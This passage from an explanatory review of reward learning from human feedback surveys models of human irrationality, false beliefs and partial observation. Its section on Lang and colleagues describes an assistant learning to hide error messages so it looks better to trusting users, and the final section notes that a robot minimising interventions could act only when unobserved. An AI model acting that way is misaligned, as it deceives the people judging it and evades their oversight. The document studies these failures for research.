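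Ghosal and colleagues give two reasons for this asymmetry. If the person never makes mistakes, the true reward is among the best-fitting ones whatever β the robot assumes. If the person makes a mistake, the probability the model assigns to that mistake under the true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed β grows. They recommend erring toward a low β when no good estimate is available.

They also simulated people with systematic biases. Some didn't look far enough ahead, some cared mostly about the most intense moment of a run, and some overestimated the chance of a good outcome. For demonstrations, fitting β improved the learned reward for the first two groups but not for the optimists. The best β for an optimist varied with the reward, so an estimate from practice tasks didn't carry over to a new task. For very short-sighted people, β was stable and the model fitted their behaviour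 well, but it fitted almost equally well under every candidate reward, so a good fit to behaviour is not evidence that the reward is right. A program that was given the exact bias often did far better than one that only fitted β.

Seven people then gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned rewards. The program fitted β on four of the rewards and tested it on the fifth. Fitting β improved the rewards learned from demonstrations, where the researchers had deliberately made the controls slippery. It made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Fitting helped most when the program could choose which kind of feedback to request. The study is small, and a real supervisor's reward usually isn't known. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that asking people to adopt a known reward may be difficult outside the laboratory.

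### When comparisons are more informative than demonstrations

Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations are more informative than comparisons only when people are fairly rational. At low values of β, comparisons were more informative, even though the simulated people had the same β for both. This is surprising because a demonstration is a choice among every path the person could have taken, while a comparison is a choice between two.

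The reason is that most possible demonstrations reveal very little. Suppose a yard has 100 routes, one worth 1 point and the rest worth 0, and the robot has narrowed the valuable route down to four candidates. At β = 10, the person almost always demonstrates the valuable route, so a demonstration provides 1.99 bits of information, while a comparison between two of the candidates provides 0.50. At β = 1, the person usually demonstrates one of the 96 routes that the robot already knows to be worthless, so a demonstration provides only 0.01 bits. A comparison provides 0.08 bits, because the robot has excluded those 96 routes from it.

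The advice to start with demonstrations and then refine the reward with comparisons therefore mainly suits people who can operate the robot well. A robot that chooses its own questions also uses β twice, first to decide what to ask and then to interpret the answer. In one simulation, where people were much better at comparisons (β = 10) than at demonstrations (β = 0.1), using the correct β mattered most for choosing the questions. In another, where the default β was too high for every kind of feedback, it mattered most for interpreting the answers.

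### Simulated teachers with known faults

Developers can test how well an algorithm tolerates mistakes by simulating people who make them. *B-Pref* starts with a perfect teacher, who always prefers the clip with the larger summed reward, and adds one fault or habit at a time:

| Teacher | How they answer |
|---|---|
| Noisy | By Bradley–Terry choice with β = 1 |
| Short-sighted | By a weighted sum in which each earlier step counts 0.9 times as much as the next |
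| Careless | Correctly, except that 10% of answers are reversed |
| Skips questions | Refuses to answer if both clips are poor |
| Allows ties | Calls clips equal if their sums are close |

*B-Pref*'s short-sighted teacher gives a step ten steps before the end of the clip only 35% of the weight of the last one. It models a person who remembers the end of the clip best, whereas Ghosal and colleagues' short-sighted people neglect what will happen later. *B-Pref*'s teacher would rate a delivery robot highly if it stumbled near the ledge and then walked smoothly to the door. A person with the other kind of short-sightedness might praise a robot that is walking smoothly towards the ledge.

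The benchmark compares two algorithms on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. PrefPPO is an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method. PEBBLE lets the agent explore before asking the first question, and recalculates the rewards of its stored experience whenever the reward network changes. Both did fairly well when the teacher's answers were correct, even if the teacher skipped questions or allowed ties, but often did poorly with the noisy and careless teachers. PEBBLE was better in most of the environments, so the teachers' faults mainly lowered performance and generally did not change which algorithm did better.

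On the hardest walking task, the agent learned more from teachers who skipped questions or allowed ties than from the perfect teacher. The perfect teacher has to prefer one clip even when the two are nearly identical, which may teach the network to exaggerate trivial differences. Training on slightly uncertain labels instead of certain ones, a common remedy for wrong labels, didn't help.

Lindner and El-Assady call the benchmark a promising step, but object that its simulated teachers are based neither on human data nor on research into cognitive biases. An algorithm that tolerates having 10% of answers reversed at random may still fail with a person whose mistakes are all biased in the same direction.

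### Similar options and lasting habits

Boltzmann choice has a flaw that appears only when there are more than two options. Suppose the path along the ledge is wide enough for ten slightly different routes, each worth 6, and the one long route is worth 8. At β = 1, the formula predicts that the supervisor will demonstrate the long route 42% of the time, compared with 88% if the ledge path counts as a single route. The prediction changes only because the designer has divided the ledge path more finely, even though the yard and the supervisor's preferences are the same.

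This also distorts what the robot learns. If falls don't matter, and each ledge route is worth 9, the probability of demonstrating the long route is only 4%. One demonstration of the long route then favours "falls matter" by 12 to 1, when it should favour it by about 3 to 1. In 2020, Bobu and colleagues proposed fixing this by counting similar options as one. Dividing the weight of each ledge route by ten restores the original probabilities. But the designer must then decide what makes two routes similar, and a robot that doesn't know about a relevant feature could merge routes that the supervisor considers very different.

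Boltzmann choice also wrongly treats each error as independent of the last. Suppose the supervisor demonstrates the long route ten times and passes to the left of a tree each time, although both sides are equally good. Boltzmann choice still gives a 50% chance of passing on the left next time. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) instead assume that each person has a lasting way of behaving, and start with a probability distribution over such ways. If every probability of going left was equally plausible at first, ten passes on the left raise the prediction for the next one to 11/12, or 92%. This helps a robot predict the person, but the robot still has to decide whether the habit reflects something the supervisor wants, such as avoiding a flower bed on the right.

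### A separate β for each comparison

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, lower β for individual answers that seem to result from a known bias. Their main example is a question about Linda, who studied philosophy and cares about discrimination. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That is impossible, because every bank teller who is active in the feminist movement is also a bank teller.

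A language model judges the probability D that the chosen answer reflects a bias, and the program sets

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\big(-k(\theta - D)\big)}$$

where θ is the value of D at which β falls to 0.5, and k sets how steeply it falls. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, an answer with D = 0.2 gets β = 0.95 and one with D = 0.8 gets β = 0.05. At the start of training, each comparison pulls on the reward in proportion to its β, so a single sound answer outweighs three biased ones. The judgement applies to the answer and not to the question, so a person who avoids the trap keeps full weight.

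The main test used a data set of about 29,000 cases covering 29 biases. The researchers labelled the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the correct one. A language model trained on these labels with a fixed β chose the correct answer about 2% of the time, whether β was 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1, as expected if a constant β only rescales the reward. With a separate β for each comparison, the model chose correctly 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before training. On an unrelated test of truthfulness, the trained model did about as well as the original.

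These results show that the method can undo a bias that the judge detects, but not how often the judge would detect the biases of real people, because the researchers constructed the biased labels themselves. The judge was right in 82% of pairs after the researchers used 20 annotated examples of each bias to find where it was usually wrong and reversed its verdicts there. For 21 biases on which the judge was more than 85% accurate, the trained model's accuracy was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For the four on which the judge was less than 55% accurate, the gain was at most 1 point.

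In effect, the judge supplies part of the answer. This is reasonable for the Linda problem, which has a correct answer, but it is harder to defend when a supervisor prefers a route for reasons the judge considers irrational. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism but say they reinterpret answers only where psychologists have long documented the errors.

### Limited attention and a reversed ranking

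A near-even split of answers can mean that two clips are almost equally good, or that the difference between them is large but hard to notice. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models both cases by giving each comparison its own β and a default preference η:

$$\ln\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = \eta + \beta\,[v(A) - v(B)]$$

The idea comes from the theory of rational inattention, in which acquiring information about the options reduces a person's utility. If each unit of information reduces utility by κ, the best strategy gives log-odds of this form with β = 1/κ. On this reading, β measures both how easy the comparison is and how careful the person is. Xing uses the theory to motivate the formula but does not claim to derive every case of it.

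Differences that are hard to notice take many more labels to learn about. If the values of two clips differ by 2 points, any method needs at least 81 labels at β = 0.1, and 8,100 at β = 0.01, to tell which clip is better with at most a 5% chance of error.

If attention varies between comparisons, Bradley–Terry can also rank options wrongly even when most people prefer the better option in every pair. In Xing's example, options A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0. Suppose they are routes, and the same camera recorded B and C, which makes the difference between them obvious. People prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60%, and B to C 88%. If each pair comes up equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry values are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so the robot wrongly concludes that B is the best route.

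No set of values can fit all three percentages. The log-odds are 0.4 for A over B and 2.0 for B over C, so Bradley–Terry requires 2.4 for A over C, or a preference of 92%. Because the observed preference is only 60%, the fit moves the values of A and C closer together, which lowers A's value by more than B's. Without the comparisons of A with C, the fitted values would be 2.4 for A, 2.0 for B and 0 for C, which is the right order. Adding those comparisons makes the ranking worse, even though the majority judgement about that pair is correct. Shapira and colleagues constructed a similar case with four chatbot replies. People's average log-odds favoured the agreeing replies, but the Bradley–Terry fit gave the correcting ones a higher average reward.

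How often this happens in practice is less clear. Xing examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two language models. Excluding ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 32 models. Xing found that 4.2% of the log-odds could not be represented by any single set of values, compared with an average of 2.5% from chance alone. A difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. However, the best single score lost only about 0.003 bits per comparison, part of which was sampling noise, and the evidence weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. The misfit could also come from combining votes across people and questions when preferences differ between them, so it doesn't establish that attention was the cause.

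### When small modelling errors matter

Some errors in the human model leave the robot's choices unchanged, such as a β that is wrong by the same factor everywhere. A default tendency that depends only on the option itself, such as favoring short replies, is more misleading. Bradley–Terry can fit it perfectly by adding it to the reward, so a good fit doesn't rule out this error.

Other errors in the model are small but can cause large errors in the estimated reward, because Bradley–Terry converts probabilities into log-odds. Suppose people click the wrong button 1% of the time and the model ignores this. If they really prefer a clip 60% of the time, misclicks reduce the observed rate to 59.8%, and the estimated difference in value barely changes, from 0.41 to 0.40. If they really prefer it 99.9% of the time, the observed rate is 98.9%, and the estimated difference falls from 6.9 to 4.5.

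Shapira and colleagues prove a bound with the same pattern. If all the probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, an average error of e in the fitted probabilities can shift the average reward gap between agreeing and correcting replies by at most

$$\frac{e}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

The error grows by a factor of at most 4.2 when δ = 0.4, but by a factor of up to 101 when δ = 0.01. Mistakes therefore need the most careful modeling when comparisons are one-sided.

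A few strong preferences can outweigh a majority of weak ones. Suppose people choose an agreeing reply over a correction with probability 0.6 for 90% of agreeing replies, and with probability 0.01 for the other 10%. Agreement wins 54% of the comparisons overall, but its average log-odds are −0.09, so the learned reward favours correction on average. The model is right in this example, and the result is unexpected only because winning more often doesn't imply a higher average value.

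### Separating goals from biases

All of these repairs need some knowledge of how people err, and behaviour alone cannot provide it. A supervisor who picks the long route 88% of the time may have β = 1 and value it 2 points more than the ledge. They may equally have β = −1 and value it 2 points less, which would mean they usually act against their own wishes. Both explanations predict the same choices, although the second is absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann made this argument in 2018 about inferring the preferences of irrational agents in general.

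Xing proves a version of this result for comparisons. For any values of the options and any β of zero or more for each pair, a suitable default preference for each pair reproduces every observed percentage. More answers, a larger network or a prior over rewards cannot remove this ambiguity without an assumption that distinguishes values from defaults. If the robot assumes that there are no defaults and that β is positive, the majority's choice in each pair shows which option is better, but the size of the majority still doesn't show by how much.

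Assuming that people are nearly rational is not always the most informative choice. Horter and colleagues cite Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) for the finding that correctly modelling a person's irrationality can allow better inferences than perfectly rational behaviour would. For example, suppose a delivery is worth 10 points to a supervisor, and a robot is trying to infer whether a stop at a pond is worth 0 or 2. There is no time for both. A far-sighted supervisor makes the delivery in either case, so the robot learns nothing about the pond. A supervisor who looks only a few steps ahead stops at the pond if they enjoy it, so the robot can learn its value. But if the robot wrongly assumes that this supervisor is far-sighted, it will take a stop at the pond to mean that the pond is worth more than the delivery.

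The robot could try to learn the bias and the reward together. Rohin Shah and colleagues attempted this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019). Lindner and El-Assady describe the results of such work as mixed, and Horter and colleagues say it often works better when the robot starts from known biases.

Evidence other than the choices themselves can also help. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so they knew how much closer one bar was than the other. The effect of this difference on people's choices varied sixfold between participants, which is direct evidence that one β doesn't suit everybody. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.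 A single answer carried almost no information about the size of the difference (0.0001 bits), while the response time carried 0.035 bits.

This is still very little information per answer, and judging angles differs from judging a robot's behaviour. A slow answer may also come from a distracted supervisor. But a system that collects comparisons can record response times with almost no extra effort, and they may help it distinguish clips that are nearly equal from clips whose difference people failed to see.

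## What happens when the person's beliefs are wrong or incomplete

A supervisor who answers every question carefully can still mislead the robot if their beliefs are wrong or incomplete. They may think a dry ledge is slippery, expect the robot to steer worse than it does, or see only part of what it did. The resulting errors are systematic, so they don't average out as responses accumulate.

### The matched-dynamics assumption

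An environment's dynamics are the probabilities of each next state after an action, such as the chance of sliding off a ledge. Most models of humans assume that the person knows these probabilities and judges behaviour by them. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, call this the matched-dynamics assumption and note that researchers often make it without realising it.

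Suppose the ledge is dry and the delivery robot never falls, so the ledge route is worth 9 and the long route 8. A mistaken supervisor thinks the robot has a 10% chance of falling and that a fall would lose 30 points, so they subtract 3 points and value the ledge route at 6. Another supervisor knows the ledge is safe but dislikes having the robot on ledges, and also subtracts 3 points. At β = 1, both pick the long route 88% of the time. If stopping the robot is worth 7, both stop it on the ledge 73% of the time.

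A robot that assumes matched dynamics, and whose model correctly rules out a fall here, infers that both people dislike ledges. For the mistaken supervisor, it gives up a point on every delivery and will also avoid other ledges, including ones this supervisor knows are safe.

The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Suppose the robot has a 10% chance of falling, but the supervisor thinks the ledge is dry and values that route at 9. The supervisor's choices imply that the ledge is worth 1 point more than the long route. The robot's model includes the risk, so it can fit these choices only by assigning no penalty to a fall. On another ledge, where the robot would fall half the time, it would still cross, for an average return of 9 − 15 = −6.

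### A randomised trial of false beliefs

Shaheen and colleagues tested whether beliefs about the dynamics change the feedback people give. They recruited 211 people, mostly undergraduates at Arizona State University, to plan a cartoon elf's route to a cookie. Each map was a 6 × 12 grid of tiles with 12 to 25 holes. The elf can safely walk beside holes on stable ground, but on slippery ground she has a one in three chance of falling in from a tile beside a hole, so the best route keeps away from the holes.

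Everyone had the same goal, to reach the cookie without falling. The experimenters randomly assigned each person to maps of dry grass or of ice, then to one of two texts. One text described the ground as stable and the cliff edges as completely safe. The other described extremely slippery tiles that sloped towards the cliffs. Participants rated how likely the elf was to slip on a route along the edge, then gave three kinds of feedback in random order:

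- In the comparison game, they picked the better of two routes.
- In the correction game, they dragged points on a planned route.
- In the "off" game, they placed up to five obstacles. The elf kept her route up to an obstacle and planned a new one from there.

Participants never saw the elf walk a planned route, because seeing her slip or stay upright could have changed their beliefs partway through. The researchers scored feedback by how close the resulting route came to the best route for slippery ground rather than stable ground.

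The table shows the effect of the reassuring text compared with the warning, in standard deviations. The indirect effect is the part mediated by perceived risk, and equals the product of the two columns before it.

| Picture | Text's effect on perceived risk | Perceived risk's effect on caution | Indirect effect (95% interval) | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | −1.326 | 0.448 | −0.593 (−0.920 to −0.292) | −0.475 |
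| Ice | −0.918 | 0.356 | −0.327 (−0.547 to −0.149) | −0.662 |

Both intervals exclude zero, which supports the claim that beliefs about the ground shape feedback. But the measured belief accounts for only a little over half of the text's total effect on grass, and a third on ice. A single five-point rating may have missed some of what people believed. The texts also opened with "Relax" and "BE CAREFUL!", which may have changed how cautious people wanted to be as well as what they believed about the ground.

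The evidence that the text affected people's planned routes is also stronger than the evidence that their beliefs did, because the experimenters randomised only the text. Anxiety, for example, might make a person both rate the edge as riskier and plan a wider detour. The experimenters reduced this problem by adjusting for the ratings and routes they collected before showing the text.

There was no detectable difference between the three kinds of feedback (p ≥ 0.120 in every test). This gives no reason to expect that switching from comparisons to corrections, or combining them, would remove the error caused by false beliefs, though it doesn't prove that false beliefs affect all three equally.

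Unlike an ordinary stop, the "off" game has the elf continue by another route, and the person can keep adding obstacles until they like the route. The game therefore provides little evidence about an emergency button that someone presses in a hurry. The trial also used a simple grid and an unusually stark contrast between safe and dangerous ground.

Real supervisors usually see the robot act, which might correct a false belief. However, someone who thinks the ledge is slippery will stop the robot before it gets there and never see it cross safely. Shaheen and colleagues raise this problem and add that people often keep their beliefs about risk despite contrary evidence.

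### Beliefs about the agent's ability

A supervisor who understands the ledge perfectly may still misjudge the robot. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, replace the perfect agent of the regret model with the one the person imagines. If π̂ is the policy that the person expects the robot to have after training, the value of a clip becomes

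$$v(A) = \sum_{t \in A} \gamma^t\big[Q^{\hat\pi}(s_t,a_t) - V^{\hat\pi}(s_t)\big]$$

and goes into the Bradley–Terry formula as usual. MILE uses a similar mental model to predict interventions.

On the dry ledge, a robot that steers perfectly earns 9 points, while a clumsy one that falls 10% of the time earns 6. Either robot earns 8 on the long route. If the supervisor expects perfect steering, they teach the robot to take the ledge, and it loses 2 points if it stays clumsy. If they expect clumsiness, they teach it to take the long route, and it loses 1 point if it becomes skilful.

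Dandekar and colleagues argue that the ideal belief is the one that leads to the best policy the robot can learn from the available clips. If people gave unlimited error-free comparisons and the robot could learn any policy, people should assume the robot will behave perfectly. Otherwise, the ideal belief depends on the limits of training, which nobody knows exactly in advance. In a simple setting with error-free comparisons of single steps, the researchers prove that misjudging the value of one action by δ lowers the return by at most δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.1 could lower the return by up to 10 points.

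They also simulated an agent on a small grid with a goal worth 200 points and cliffs that cost 200. To represent limited ability, the agent moved at random with a fixed probability. A simulated person assumed some probability of these random moves when giving comparisons. The table shows the agent's average return after training.

| Random moves the person assumes | Agent never moves at random | 10% random | 30% random | 50% random |
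|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

A correct belief gave the best result for three of the four agents. The exception, an agent with 10% random moves, learned more from a person who thought it was perfect. In this grid, at least, underestimating a capable agent lowered results more than overestimating a poor one. Underestimating the perfect agent lowered the result by 4 to 6 points, whereas treating the two agents that made the most random moves as perfect lowered it by about 0.4 and 1.1 points.

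Dandekar and colleagues tested whether people's comparisons depend on such beliefs. One group of participants watched a video of a simulated car obeying the traffic laws and overtaking safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw no video. All of them then compared 15 pairs of clips. The car drove legally in both clips of each pair, quickly in one and more cautiously in the other. The analysis covered 138 of the 259 participants, 46 in each group, after attention checks and random removal to equalise the groups.

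People who had seen the crashes preferred cautious driving more than people who had seen the safe drive did (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the control group. The analysis included only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence, so a video that changed people's confidence could have changed which answers were included. Participants who watched the crash video wrote more negative comments about the car's skills, which suggests that the video changed their beliefs. But seeing a crash may also remind people how much they care about safety, which would produce the same preference for caution.

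### When the person sees only part of the behaviour

Some of what an agent does may be hidden from the person judging it. A supervisor whose camera covers only the door can't tell whether the delivery robot came along the ledge. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model a person who sees observations o and forms a belief B(τ | o) about which trajectory τ produced them. The person judges by the average return under that belief:

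$$G_{\text{obs}}(o) = \sum_{\tau} B(\tau \mid o)\, G(\tau)$$

Here G(τ) is the true return. If the states fully determine the observations, an algorithm that ignores this belief learns G_obs instead of G(τ), however many comparisons it receives, and the agent then maximises how good its behaviour looks to the person.

Lang and colleagues' main example is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose an installation is worth 3 points if it succeeds and −5 if it fails, and it succeeds half the time. Hiding the errors lowers the value of a failure to −6, because the user can't diagnose it. When the log is blank, the user doesn't know whether the assistant left the system alone, which is worth 0, or hid a failure. A trusting user puts the chance of a hidden failure at 20%, so a blank log looks worth 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−6) = −1.2. A suspicious user puts it at 90%, so a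 blank log looks worth −5.4. The assistant can also leave the system alone and write a long log to prove it, which is worth −0.5 because the user has to spend time reading the log.

| What the assistant does | True value | Looks to a trusting user | Looks to a suspicious user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the system alone | 0 | −1.2 | −5.4 |
| Leaves it alone and writes a long log | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
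| Tries to install and shows errors | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Tries to install and hides errors | −1.5 | 0.9 | −1.2 |

When trained on the trusting user's comparisons, the assistant learns to hide errors, which is the worst of the four options. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation because the agent looks better than it is, though the term doesn't imply that it intends to deceive. When trained on the suspicious user's comparisons, the assistant writes long logs that nobody needs. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, in which the agent gives up some reward to avoid looking worse than it is. They prove that if observations aren't random, any policy that maximises the learned return but isn't truly optimal must have at least one of these faults.

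The user values the assistant's policy incorrectly because their beliefs don't change when the policy does. A user who knew that the assistant always tries to install and hides errors would read every blank log as a failure and value the policy correctly, at −1.5. Lang and colleagues consider it unrealistic for a user to know this much.

Knowing the user's beliefs can help the algorithm, but may not be enough to determine what they value. If it knows that the trusting user assigns 20% to a hidden failure, it can infer from their comparisons that 80% of the value of leaving the system alone plus 20% of the value of a hidden failure equals −1.2. Values of 0 and −6 fit this, but so do −1.5 and 0, which would make hiding errors harmless. If the user also judges a session in which they can see that the assistant changed nothing, that judgment fixes the first value at 0 and therefore the second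 at −6. Lang and colleagues show that this ambiguity disappears in some environments but can lead to arbitrarily bad policies in others. In what they describe as proof-of-concept experiments, modelling the person's limited view could improve performance.

### When the algorithm misjudges the hidden state

The algorithm can also be wrong about what happened in a clip. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study an algorithm that can't see the true state and estimates it from observations, using a learned model of the environment. They bound the error in the reward it learns from comparisons. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound has the form

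$$\text{reward error} \lesssim \frac{1}{\rho}\sqrt{\frac{d}{N}} + C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

N is the number of comparisons, d is the number of reward features, and ε is the average error in the algorithm's beliefs along a trajectory. ρ measures how informative the least informative comparisons are, and C depends on the problem. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the first term but leaves the second unchanged. Halving the second term requires reducing ε to a quarter of its value. Once N is on the order of 1/ε, collecting more comparisons does little to improve the guarantee.

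The bound is more useful for how it separates the two errors than for its size. If the total reward of a trajectory can reach 5, ρ is about 1/22,000, so the guarantee allows errors far larger than an algorithm would probably make. The proof also requires the effect of the environment's past to fade fairly quickly, which may not happen when the dynamics are nearly deterministic.

Zolnouri and Cayci assume that the comparisons reflect correct beliefs, so their bound doesn't cover a supervisor with a false belief, such as one who thinks a dry ledge is slippery.

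### Inferring beliefs and reward together

One remedy is to treat the person's beliefs as another unknown to estimate. Reddy, Dragan and Levine take a first step in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), attributing people's poor actions to a misunderstanding of the dynamics and estimating what they must believe. Gong and Zhang say in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?* (2020) that this method requires knowing the person's reward in advance.

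For example, the experimenters could give the supervisor a practice task in which a delivery earns 10 points and a fall loses 30. If the supervisor picks the long route 88% of the time at β = 1, they act as if the ledge were worth 2 points less than the long route, or 6. The ledge would be worth 9 without falls, so they must believe that the chance of a fall is 3/30, or 10%. The robot can then use this estimate to interpret the supervisor's responses when it doesn't know the reward.

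Gong and Zhang infer the reward and the believed dynamics at the same time from ratings. They assume that the person works out how the robot ought to act, given what they want and what they believe the robot can do, then rates the actual behaviour by how well it matches:

$$\text{expected rating} = \text{top rating} \times \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi_h(a_i \mid s_i)\Big)^{1/n}$$

Here π_h(a | s) is the probability of action a under the behaviour the person expects. If the robot takes two actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, their geometric mean is 0.6, so the expected rating is 6 out of 10. The algorithm searches for rewards and beliefs that make the recorded ratings likely.

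Gong and Zhang's motivating example is a robot vacuum cleaner that avoids the living room because it gets stuck on hardwood floors. An owner who doesn't know this gives it a low rating. An algorithm that assumes the owner understands what the robot can do would have to attribute the rating to the owner's preferences, while Gong and Zhang's can also attribute it to the owner's mistaken belief that the robot could have cleaned the room.

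Experiments tested the method on a 7 × 7 grid with simulated people who, for instance, thought the up and down controls were reversed. A user study involved a robot whose appearance gave people false ideas of what it could do. In the reported results, the method recovered people's preferences better than the alternatives, and methods that assumed correct beliefs could infer the opposite of what people wanted.

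However, their algorithm estimates a separate probability distribution for every action in every state. Even the small grid has 49 × 4 = 196 distributions, which is a lot to learn from ratings, so the result depends on the assumptions the algorithm starts with.

The robot also needs situations in which beliefs and wants predict different responses. Suppose part of the ledge has a railing, and both of the original supervisors can see that nothing could fall there. The one who feared a fall now values the ledge at 9 and picks the long route only 27% of the time, while the one who dislikes ledges still picks it 88% of the time. A single choice of the ledge would be evidence, by about 6 to 1, that the supervisor had feared a fall rather than disliked ledges. If the robot never shows them a ledge with a railing, it has to rely on its prior assumptions to tell the two supervisors apart.

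### Informing the person

Correcting a person's belief may be easier than inferring it. In the trial by Shaheen and colleagues, a few lines of text changed people's perception of the risk by around one standard deviation, even when the text contradicted the picture. But text can also mislead people. Some participants had judged the ground correctly from the picture, and the text then gave them a false belief about it.

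Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling people about the agent's known limitations, such as an unusually wide turning circle, and collecting comparisons in rounds, with videos of the agent's latest behaviour shown between rounds. Their driving study shows that a video can shift people's comparisons, but they didn't train a car on those comparisons, so the study provides no evidence that informed people teach better.

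Videos also show what the agent can do now, while the ideal belief in the theory is about what it will be able to do after training. A person who watches an early, clumsy version may become too pessimistic. In the grid simulation, pessimism about a capable agent was the most damaging mistake. Regular updates would reduce this problem as the agent improves, but the earliest comparisons might still make it too cautious.

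When behaviour is hidden, a developer can show the person more of it, for example by preventing the assistant from suppressing error messages. This is less practical when a log runs to thousands of lines. Lang and colleagues cite a proposal to let evaluators question the AI system about what it knows of the hidden state, but nobody has worked out how to do this reliably.

### People who are still learning

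Most methods for inferring what a person wants assume that the person's behaviour doesn't change over time. But a new supervisor may steer the delivery robot along both routes for a week before settling on one. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what an observer can infer from the actions of someone who is still learning which actions are good. The person experiences the rewards, but the observer sees only the person's actions, so the results apply more directly to steering during a takeover than to comparisons.

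What an observer can infer from a person whose beliefs are wrong or incomplete depends on how the person learns. If the observer knows only that the person's average regret per step shrinks towards zero, the observer can identify the best action but generally not the value of any other. For example, a supervisor who always steers along the long route behaves the same way whether the ledge is disastrous or just as good. The robot can copy the long route, but if a fallen tree blocks it, the robot has no basis for choosing between taking the ledge and staying at home.

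Someone who keeps making occasional mistakes reveals more. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also consider a person who follows Boltzmann choice with a known β, using estimates of the rewards that become accurate over time. The observer calculates the share p(a) of choices that went to each of the K actions, and estimates

$$\hat r(a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\ln p(a) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{a'} \ln p(a')\Big)$$

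Suppose the long route is really worth 2 points more than the ledge, and β = 1. The supervisor is confused at first and picks at random for 20 choices, then takes the long route 88% of the time. After 100 choices, the long route's share is about 80%, which gives an estimated difference of 1.4 points. After 1,000 choices, the share is 87% and the estimate is 1.9. The error shrinks because the random choices make up a smaller share of the record.

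Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error shrinks in this way if the person learns fast enough. The guarantee is weak when the person rarely takes some action, because there are few mistakes to estimate its value from. Their paper is purely theoretical, and they acknowledge that the Boltzmann learner doesn't capture people's limited ability to estimate values. It also excludes a supervisor who never learns that the ledge is dry because they always stop the robot before it gets there.

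### Personal, contextual and changing models

Lindner and El-Assady argue that human models should be personal, contextual and dynamic. A conscientious person may judge the same behaviour differently from a careless one, and a novice who can't give a good demonstration may still recognise one. Context matters because a doctor may check an AI system's information more carefully than someone asking a phone assistant a question. The model also has to change over time, since people learn about the system and their energy and motivation vary.

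Lindner and El-Assady's paper lists 18 research questions and contains no experiments. Later studies of beliefs support part of its argument, because a short text or a video changed the feedback that people gave on the same task. The studies covered here offer less support for the part about personal traits, and one of the paper's questions is whether any measurable personality trait affects feedback clearly enough to be useful.

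A fixed model can fail badly when a belief changes. Suppose the mistaken supervisor picks the long route 88% of the time until they see the robot cross the ledge safely, and 27% of the time afterward, though what they want hasn't changed. If the robot pools equal numbers of choices from the two periods, it sees the long route picked 57% of the time and infers that the supervisor values it 0.3 points more than the ledge. With correct beliefs, the supervisor would value the ledge 1 point more than the long route.

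The robot could instead use only recent choices, but then it would have less data. If the supervisor's true rate is 88%, the standard error of an estimate from 1,000 choices is about 1 percentage point, compared with 4.6 points from the last 50. A robot that relies only on recent choices will therefore sometimes treat a run of chance errors as a change in the supervisor's beliefs, while one that also relies on much older choices will keep acting on beliefs the supervisor no longer holds.

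## How an agent plans when it can predict an intervention

A delivery robot that can predict interventions might avoid them by staying off the ledge, or by using the ledge only when nobody can see the robot. The supervisor wants the robot to stay off the ledge, but a robot that only minimises interventions may rate both plans equally.

### Steering away from predicted disengagements

Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020), in *LaND*, taught a small wheeled robot to drive along pavements using little more than its supervisor's interventions. A person followed with a remote control and disengaged the robot's autonomy when it hit something or drove into the street or a driveway, or was about to. The person then steered it back to the pavement and let it continue. The method learns from the timing of these takeovers and doesn't copy the steering.

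Every half metre, the robot recorded its camera image, its steering command and whether the person had disengaged it. A neural network learned from these records to take the current image and a sequence of H future steering commands, and to predict the probability d̂ of being disengaged at each step. To drive, the robot searches thousands of candidate sequences for the one with the lowest cost:

$$\sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \Big(\hat d_{t+h} + \alpha\,\|a_{t+h} - g\|^2\Big)$$

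Here g is the direction to take at a junction and α is its weight. The test routes had no junctions, so Kahn and colleagues set α to 0 and the robot planned only to avoid disengagements. The robot carries out the first command, takes a new image and plans again. The researchers retrain the network as more driving data comes in.

When a training sequence reaches a disengagement before its last step, the algorithm fills the remaining steps with random commands and labels them all as disengaged. In an eight-step plan, a disengagement predicted with certainty at the second step therefore adds a penalty of 7, and one at the last step adds a penalty of 1. If the planner can't avoid a disengagement, it favors plans that delay it, and a disengagement just after the last step adds no penalty.

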